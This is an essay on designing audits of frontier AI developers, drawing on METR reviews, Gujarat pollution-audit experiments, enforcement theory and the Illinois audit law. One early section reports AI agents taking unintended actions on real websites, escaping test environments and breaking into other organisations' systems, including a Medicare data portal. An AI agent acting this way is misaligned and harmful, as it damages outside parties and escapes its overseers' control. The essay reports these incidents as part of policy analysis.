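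Anthropic also invited this scrutiny. A company with more to hide could have refused, and METR could not have forced it to accept. METR's reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find important errors without the threat of a fine when the company cooperates. They are little guide to what happens when a company doesn't cooperate, which is why peer review of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant failed for years.

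### Incidents, regulators and candour

In 2026 developers had to decide how much to reveal about their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. Both companies also disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

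These disclosures came before any regulator had punished a developer for such an incident. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. If the companies conclude that their openness prompted the Commission's plan, they may disclose less next time. But the European rules penalise misleading answers, so an investigation could also make the companies disclose facts they would otherwise have withheld.

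It is too soon to know whether the prospect of an investigation has changed what either company discloses, and the number of published incidents will be a poor guide even later. Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now runs its frontier training without it. If both companies publish fewer incidents in 2027, that may be because fewer agents escaped.

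AI developers were already less than fully candid before Europe intervened. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. Calvin also criticises a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. It may have believed the explanation when it wrote the letter, but that explanation also reflected best on its product.

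Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which these incidents happened, according to The Next Web. While this remains unsettled, a company's lawyers can't be sure whether a frank description of a failed test is a voluntary disclosure or an admission, and cautious lawyers will probably treat it as an admission.

Employees may hold back even when their company wants to be open. Aidan Homewood and colleagues warned in 2025 that staff might censor themselves during outside reviews of whether an AI developer was following its safety framework. There seems to be no measurement of how often this happens. METR's assessment is one place to look for it, because employees' casual answers to a Slack poll ended up in an outside report and then in newspapers around the world. Staff who remember this may answer the next poll more carefully, which could make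 it more accurate, or may not answer at all.

Anthropic's new policy could help because it lets staff report possible violations through an anonymous channel and lets those with ordinary clearance read the unredacted Risk Reports. An engineer who knows that a test went badly can therefore check whether the report describes it honestly. There are no public figures on how often staff have used the channel or objected to a report.

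### Meta's research after the leaks

Meta's experience shows more specifically how fear of exposure might limit what a company knows about itself, though it concerns social media and virtual reality rather than frontier AI models. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on how the company's products affected young people, and Meta faced hearings and lawsuits. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had since restricted research into harm to children in virtual reality. They said lawyers had limited what researchers could study and record.

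Meta rejected the accusation, saying that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in the division concerned, including work on young people's safety and wellbeing.

Both sides' facts could be true. A company could approve 180 studies and still have its lawyers remove the most awkward questions. To settle the matter, one would need to know what share of proposals Meta refused or narrowed, and whether that share rose after 2021. Neither account is enough alone, because the two researchers had left Meta and publicly criticised it, while Meta had an interest in defending itself.

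If the researchers are right, the company responded to exposure by doing less research that could be exposed, much like the engineer in the earlier example who avoids blame by not running a test. This can protect a company from leaks, because a leak can reveal only research that exists. But an auditor can also ask why the research doesn't exist, at least if the company's safety framework promised it.

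### What compliance costs an AI developer

No developer seems to have published how many hours its staff spend complying with California's SB 53 or the EU's code of practice. Anthropic says it put its 2025 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost to the company, but gives no figures. Karnofsky describes a great deal of effort, also without figures.

A better-known estimate, from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, covers different rules. It put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later, so these figures can't be scaled up to a company that trains a frontier model.

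The work is not trivial. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was 186 pages long, and the company intends to publish one at least twice a year, though it would need to do some of that work anyway.

Even a good estimate in dollars could miss the main loss. Suppose that a report takes 2,000 hours of staff time at $400 an hour (again, invented numbers). The cost is $800,000, or 0.16% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, which few people would call a burden. But if all of those hours came from the twelve-person testing team in the earlier example, they would occupy the whole team for about a month. They would also exceed the 1,440 hours the team has, at 40 hours a week each, in the three weeks between the end of training and a release. Karnofsky complained about this kind of loss because he thought the people who did much of the work the policy created were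 often the ones the company most needed for something else.

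## How to design an audit that protects the work it checks

A regulator can reduce the kind of loss Karnofsky described by changing what auditors check, whose time they take and what happens after a finding. Most of these changes give auditors more discretion, for example to treat a missing signature as trivial. That is safe only if the auditors are honest, and they can lose business by being honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

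### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a certified private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollution and suggests improvements. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these rules, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they hadn't taken.

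The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years at a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The new system differed from the old one in four ways.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
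4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from their boilers, but when engineers repeated the measurement, 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

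About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few extreme readings account for part of this difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

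Making an audit more independent need not make it more burdensome for an AI developer's staff. In the plant audits, nearly all the additional pressure fell on the auditors. Nobody measured the plants' staff time, but there is little reason to expect a large increase, because each plant received the same three visits as before and, at most, an occasional extra one from an engineer. At an AI developer, a second auditor could repeat part of the first one's work from stored logs, without calling the testers back.

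The bonus rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. This also protects the people under audit, because an auditor who earns more by finding more faults will find trivial ones. But the Gujarat formula averaged the differences, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. An AI version should count errors in both directions.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A state could, for example, assign an auditor to a developer for three years and have another firm recheck a fifth of the work.

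### Where the auditor should look

A second experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, studied the regulator's own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator's staff chose. When the staff chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest.

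The researchers used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections assigned by staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model, whereas they observed the small rise in compliance directly. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better measurement would have improved its choices further.

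The two experiments are consistent with each other. Choosing the auditor at random stops a plant from shopping for a lenient one, but inspectors sent to plants at random visit many where there is nothing to find. Auditors of AI developers should therefore be free to concentrate on the riskiest work. Some checks should remain random, because auditors can target only the risks they already suspect. Doubling inspections had only a weak effect, so a longer audit may not be a better one.

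### Weighing faults by their consequences

Chile's auditors counted faults, and auctions had more steps to check than the alternatives, so officials moved away from auctions. An auditor could instead weigh each fault by what it could have led to. For an AI developer, three grades might be enough: faults that could not have changed the decision to release a model, faults that could have, and faults that made the test results unreliable.

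Gujarat provides some evidence for this approach, because its regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for the worst pollution. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Once auditors began reporting honestly, the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance, so a regulator who just counted violations would have concluded that the new system had hardly worked.

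The same result shows a drawback of weighing faults by seriousness, since plants that were moderately over the limit had little reason to improve. Small faults can also combine into a large one, as when three teams each skip a different check on the same safeguard. An auditor could record minor faults without penalty and treat a repeated pattern as a serious fault.

Nobody can yet estimate how much a given fault at an AI developer raises the chance of a catastrophe, so the severity grades auditors give will rest on opinion, and a company will argue for the lowest one. Written reasons for each grade, and a second auditor who regrades a sample, would at least make it harder for the company to get every grade lowered.

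### Punishing concealment more than error

Staff keep quiet about faults when honesty costs them more than silence, as in the example of the pilot. Let D be the penalty for a fault that someone discloses, C the penalty for one that they hide and an auditor later finds, and q the chance that the auditor finds it. A person who cares only about the penalty will disclose when

D < q·C

Suppose the penalty for a concealed mistake that the audit finds (C) is 100, and the chance of the audit finding it (q) is 0.3. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 30. If the penalty for a disclosed mistake (D) is also 100, nobody discloses. Lowering D to 20 leads everyone to disclose and weakens deterrence only a little, because the expected penalty for a careless mistake falls from 30 to 20. Setting D at zero would encourage disclosure just as well but remove the penalty for carelessness altogether.

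Protected reporting is no substitute for a capable auditor. Under the formula, when the auditor finds only one hidden fault in twenty, disclosure is worthwhile only if D is below 5.

Aviation's experience supports protecting voluntary reports of violations, although nobody has isolated how much safety its reporting schemes added. A company could abuse this protection by breaking a rule on purpose and reporting it the day before the audit. A regulator can limit this by excluding deliberate violations and anything reported after the audit begins. The protection should cover the engineer who speaks up as well as the company.

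### Making omissions visible

An engineer who ignores a strange result may leave no record for an auditor to find. To correct this, the testing software could flag unusual results, and the tester could write a line on each saying whether anyone followed it up, and why or why not. At two minutes each, 200 flags would take less than seven hours. The auditor would then read a sample and treat a missing note as a fault, but would not penalise a reasonable decision to move on.

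The main evidence for this is that inaction cost Medicare's hospitals money but usually cost Los Angeles police officers nothing, which is only suggestive.

Penalties for omission can easily go too far, as they did in the example of the engineer and the optional test. A company might also set the software to flag less, much as Meta's former researchers said its lawyers had limited what they could study. The developer and auditor should therefore agree on what counts as unusual before testing starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests further ways to find what a company has left out, such as sampling its logs at random and tracking how it used its computing power. It also proposes that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

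### Checking afterwards, except for irreversible steps

In Punjab, officials paid lower prices when they needed fewer approvals to buy things but were still audited afterwards. Auditing a testing team's work afterwards spares the team from waiting for permission, but the audit may come too late.

A rough calculation shows when early approval is worth the wait. Suppose that waiting for approval does 5 units of harm per decision and that the approver catches a serious fault in one decision out of a hundred. If the fault would do 100 units of harm and a later audit could repair 80 of them, catching it early saves 20. That averages 0.2 units per decision, far less than the harm from waiting. If the fault would do 10,000 units of harm that nobody could undo, early approval saves an average of 100 units per decision, well above the 5 lost by waiting.

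Advance checks make most sense for a short list of steps that a developer cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Other work can be audited afterwards, though a yearly audit is not always soon enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose occasional deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, a review after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring for what changes daily.

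A company will want to keep the list of advance checks short, and the regulator will want to add to it after every incident, as happened with the rules in English child protection. A requirement to remove or justify each check after two years might slow the list's growth.

### Pairing findings with help

Advice or training might correct faults that a fine alone would not, but there is little evidence for this. Nobody has separated the effect of OSHA's advice from that of its fines, and in Brazil, training from the agency that ran the audits did not make officials more willing to buy.

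An auditor who designs a developer's testing procedure also has a conflict of interest, because they are unlikely to call their own procedure inadequate a year later. The auditor can avoid this by explaining the fault and what evidence would show that it is fixed, then leaving the repair to the developer's own staff or a different firm. The auditor could then return to check the work. This costs more than having one firm do everything, and the second adviser needs time to understand the problem.

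### One set of records for several auditors

A large developer may soon answer to several American states, the European Union, its insurers and its own board. Each could ask the same few testers the same questions. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how, when reviewers work separately, boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" and gaps can remain between the reviews. The usual remedy in corporate governance is to coordinate the reviewers so that they rely on each other's work where they can.

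Suppose four auditors each need 60 hours of the testing team's time, or 240 hours in all. If the team spends 80 hours preparing one shared file and each auditor then needs 10 hours of follow-up, the total drops to 120 hours. Much of the file could come from compliance staff and automatic logs.

Four auditors who rely on the same file could all repeat its mistakes. They should share routine documents, such as test plans and staff lists, but each should be free to rerun a small sample of tests. It also makes sense to limit how many hours of testers' time an auditor may use, provided the limit lapses when the auditor finds a serious fault. Otherwise, a company could use up the hours on easy questions.

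### Starting with persuasion

A regulator still has to decide what to do with a company that ignores advice. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that the response should depend on how the company behaves. Some companies want to comply and need only an explanation, so a regulator who punishes every company loses their goodwill. Others comply only when it is profitable and will exploit a regulator who relies on persuasion alone.

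In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid. Its base is persuasion, which the regulator should use to deal with most cases. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and revocation of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. The severe penalties are rarely necessary, but they give companies a reason to listen when the regulator tries to persuade them.

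The approach depends on auditors recognising a company that has been warned before. Suppose a developer saves 10 by leaving a fault uncorrected for another year, and a repeated fault brings a penalty of 60. If next year's auditor recognises the repeat nine times in ten, the expected penalty is 54, so the developer corrects the fault. If the auditor recognises it only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 6, and the developer does better by ignoring the advice. This was the weakness at SkyWest. Rotating auditors helps to keep them independent but makes the problem worse unless each auditor passes a list of open findings to the next.

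Case histories fit the theory but don't prove it. Escalation eventually worked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but a single example can't show whether an earlier penalty would have worked faster.

Escalation also suits catastrophic risks poorly, because a regulator can't wait for a second offence if the first might kill thousands of people. When the danger is immediate, the regulator should order the company to stop at once, whatever its record. The size of any penalty can still depend on how the company behaved.

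### Leniency and capture

Critics of this approach worry about capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the company it oversees. An official who can choose between advice and a fine can favour the company by choosing advice. After a few friendly years, the official may respond to every problem with advice, as seemed to happen with Allegiant's maintenance contractor.

Strict penalties do not solve this problem and can make it worse. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Auditors hid violations anyway. A heavier penalty makes a false report worth more to the company, so the company will do more to find an auditor who will write one. If a true report would cost the company 100, it would gain by paying up to 100 for a false one. Reducing the penalty for an honest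 fault to 20 lowers that limit to 20, which reduces the pressure on the auditor.

Ayres and Braithwaite's own answer is to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in negotiations and the power to bring a case if the regulator won't. For AI, trade secrets and security limit how much such groups could see. A regulator could still publish, for each developer, how many serious findings it settled with advice, how quickly the developer corrected them and how many recurred. Outsiders would then have reason to question the regulator if it always settled a developer's findings with advice and the same problems kept recurring.

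The safeguards from Gujarat also matter here, because a lenient auditor is much less likely to be captured if the company did not choose them, does not pay them and can't predict them.

### The Illinois audit clauses

Much of the effect of the Illinois audit will depend on a few phrases in the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which deals with the safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is outside that section, as are whistleblower protections and the requirement for an anonymous staff channel. So the auditor doesn't have to check whether that channel works, even though honest internal information is one of the first things a badly designed audit could damage.

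The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". This leaves room to disregard trivial faults, but the Act doesn't define the phrase. One auditor could take it to mean that the developer completed 95% of the promised steps, and another that none of the missing steps mattered. The auditor must also describe any material deviation, explain it and give its rationale. This helps protect judgement, because a tester who departed from the plan for a good reason can have that reason recorded. The Attorney General may still seek a penalty for any failure to follow the framework, although its size must depend on the severity of the violation.

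The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed and empowered senior people to run them. This could help a safety lead whom managers often overrule. However, the report's recommendations concern how to comply with the law, so an auditor who thought a test was useless would not have to suggest a better one.

The Act bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or anyone to recheck their work. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. One difference is that the lead auditor must sign a report that the developer publishes, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so careless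 work could damage the auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a concentrated market, but note that it has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

The Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering it, and Illinois could use a similar levy to pay auditors centrally. Rechecking audits would be harder, because a developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could leave a second auditor with little to recheck.

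The Act does not reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own fault, but it bars retaliation against staff who report dangers or violations, and it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It does not allow private lawsuits, so outside groups can read the redacted report but only the Attorney General can act on it.

### Assurance levels

The Act also does not specify how deep an audit should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

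| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months reading internal records, interviewing staff and rerunning some tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
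| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years and may examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough guesses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

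An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the largest penalty Illinois can impose for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit. The $3 million maximum for later violations and the bad publicity should still make skipping an audit unattractive. Companies are more likely to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

An audit that provides more assurance may also make an organisation less healthy by discouraging frank discussion. At AAL-3, auditors would have continuous access to internal communications about safety. That would make problems harder to hide, but an engineer who knows that an auditor may read a message could decide not to write it. Automatic records of computing use would give auditors some of the same assurance without this risk.

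### Internal audit

A company can do some checks itself. Schuett proposes that a developer have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, including whether staff follow the safety framework or merely tick boxes. It could also receive concerns from whistleblowers and coordinate outside auditors, so it would be well placed to keep the shared file.

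Schuett cites research that links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have an internal audit team in the first place. He also warns that the team adds friction, that management can capture it, and that it is only as good as its members. The company pays the team's staff, so the team can't replace an outside auditor. It could answer many of the outside auditor's questions so that the testers don't have to, but only if the auditor sometimes checks its answers.

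### Auditing what staff still understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses a newer problem, which is that the people responsible for a piece of research may no longer understand it, because AI writes at least three quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper's indirect evidence is the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines of changed code in public AI projects. By June 2026 this rate had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or software may now be catching the errors they used to comment on.

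In a comprehension audit, an outside expert picks a piece of research and, at short notice, calls in the team responsible for it. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains the design, the code and the results without help from AI. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody fully understands. The team passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member can answer properly. If it fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team understands what it couldn't explain. A whole unit can lose its authority to release after repeated failures.

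If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 projects gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With five people in each meeting, the audits would take about 128 hours of staff time, plus preparation. If only one project in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 42% chance of finding no failures, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs.

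This is the only one of these proposals that directly tests the team's knowledge. It also limits the time auditors may take from each unit, weighs gaps by their importance, gives teams a chance to fix them and forbids disciplining individuals. Its weak point is that it can halt releases. A team that holds up a major launch will anger its colleagues whatever the policy says, and may choose simpler work next time. When a finding could stop the company, the auditor will also feel some of the pressure that Karnofsky described. Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot without binding restrictions, which would be a good chance to see whether staff start avoiding difficult projects.

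### Whether there are enough auditors

These audits require auditors who understand frontier AI, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the supply of such auditors as new and relatively small. Many existing organisations also depend on developers to grant them access voluntarily, so they may not be able to criticise freely. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists on contract.

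The people best able to audit a testing team often work on other testing teams. Suppose that six developers have twelve expert testers each, 72 in all, and that each audit needs two experts for a year. One audit per developer takes twelve experts. If half of the auditors come from these teams, the teams lose six people, or 8% of their staff. If four regulators each insist on a separate audit of every developer, the number of auditors rises to 48 and the teams lose 24 people, or a third of their staff. Duplicate audits could therefore harm testing teams more by hiring away their staff than by adding paperwork.

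It is also a problem when auditors leave to work for developers. Developers can usually pay more, and an auditor who hopes to join a company may not want to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction. These make auditors more independent but shrink an already small supply, so it may be better at first to bar people only from auditing companies they have recently worked for or are negotiating a job with.

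A regulator can also use scarce experts more carefully. Ordinary auditors can check dates, signatures and whether a promised test took place, leaving the experts to judge the quality of the test. People from biosecurity, nuclear safety and computer security already know part of the job and could learn the rest faster than a beginner. Developers could lend testers to audit teams for a few weeks, as nuclear companies lend staff to help review each other's plants, but AI companies compete more closely and have more secrets to protect. Software can do some routine checking, though Bodkin and colleagues would still require auditors to understand their findings well enough to defend them.

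### A late and incomplete test

An invented case shows how these choices work together. The virologist's team from the earlier examples has promised to run 40 test tasks and report five days before a model's release. Partway through, she notices the model's answers look strangely harmless. She departs from the plan and spends four days tracing the cause to a faulty filter that removes the worst answers before scoring. The team repairs the filter and repeats the affected tasks. Its report is three days late and lists six tasks as not run. A manager reads the report and releases the model on schedule.

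An auditor who counts faults arrives months later and finds ten: a late report, six missing tasks, two missing signatures and a change of plan that nobody approved. A second team at the company gets a clean result because it ran all 40 of its tasks on time, although it used the same faulty filter without noticing. The Attorney General gets a copy of the findings. The company responds by requiring written approval for any change of plan, and the next year the virologist finishes the planned tasks before she investigates anything.

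Under the redesigned system, the state assigns the auditor, who starts from the shared file and needs only an hour with the virologist. The auditor gives a fault a weight of 1 if it could not have changed the release decision, 20 if it could have, and 100 if it made the results unreliable.

| Team | Fault | Number | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late report, missing signatures, unapproved change | 4 | 1 | 4 |
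| First | Missing tasks that repeated other tasks | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| First | Missing tasks on a danger that no other task covered | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Second | Faulty filter that nobody noticed | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The first team's total is 48 and the second team's is 100, which reverses the ranking from the simple count. The virologist faces no penalty because she disclosed the gap and explained it in her notes. The auditor has a more serious question for the manager, who released the model knowing that two important tasks were missing. The auditor also asks why the second team never heard about the faulty filter.

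The company gets 14 days to run the two missing tasks and repeat the second team's test with a working filter. Another firm helps the teams share warnings better, and the auditor returns to rerun a sample. If the company misses the deadline, the Attorney General seeks a penalty. If the manager had deleted the list of missing tasks from the report, the auditor would have skipped the advice and referred the case at once. If the two missing tasks had revealed an immediate danger, the company would have had to withdraw the model while it fixed the problem.

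The second audit requires more of the auditor, who has to know enough virology to see that four of the six missing tasks repeated others and two did not. An auditor without that knowledge could do little more than count the missing tasks.
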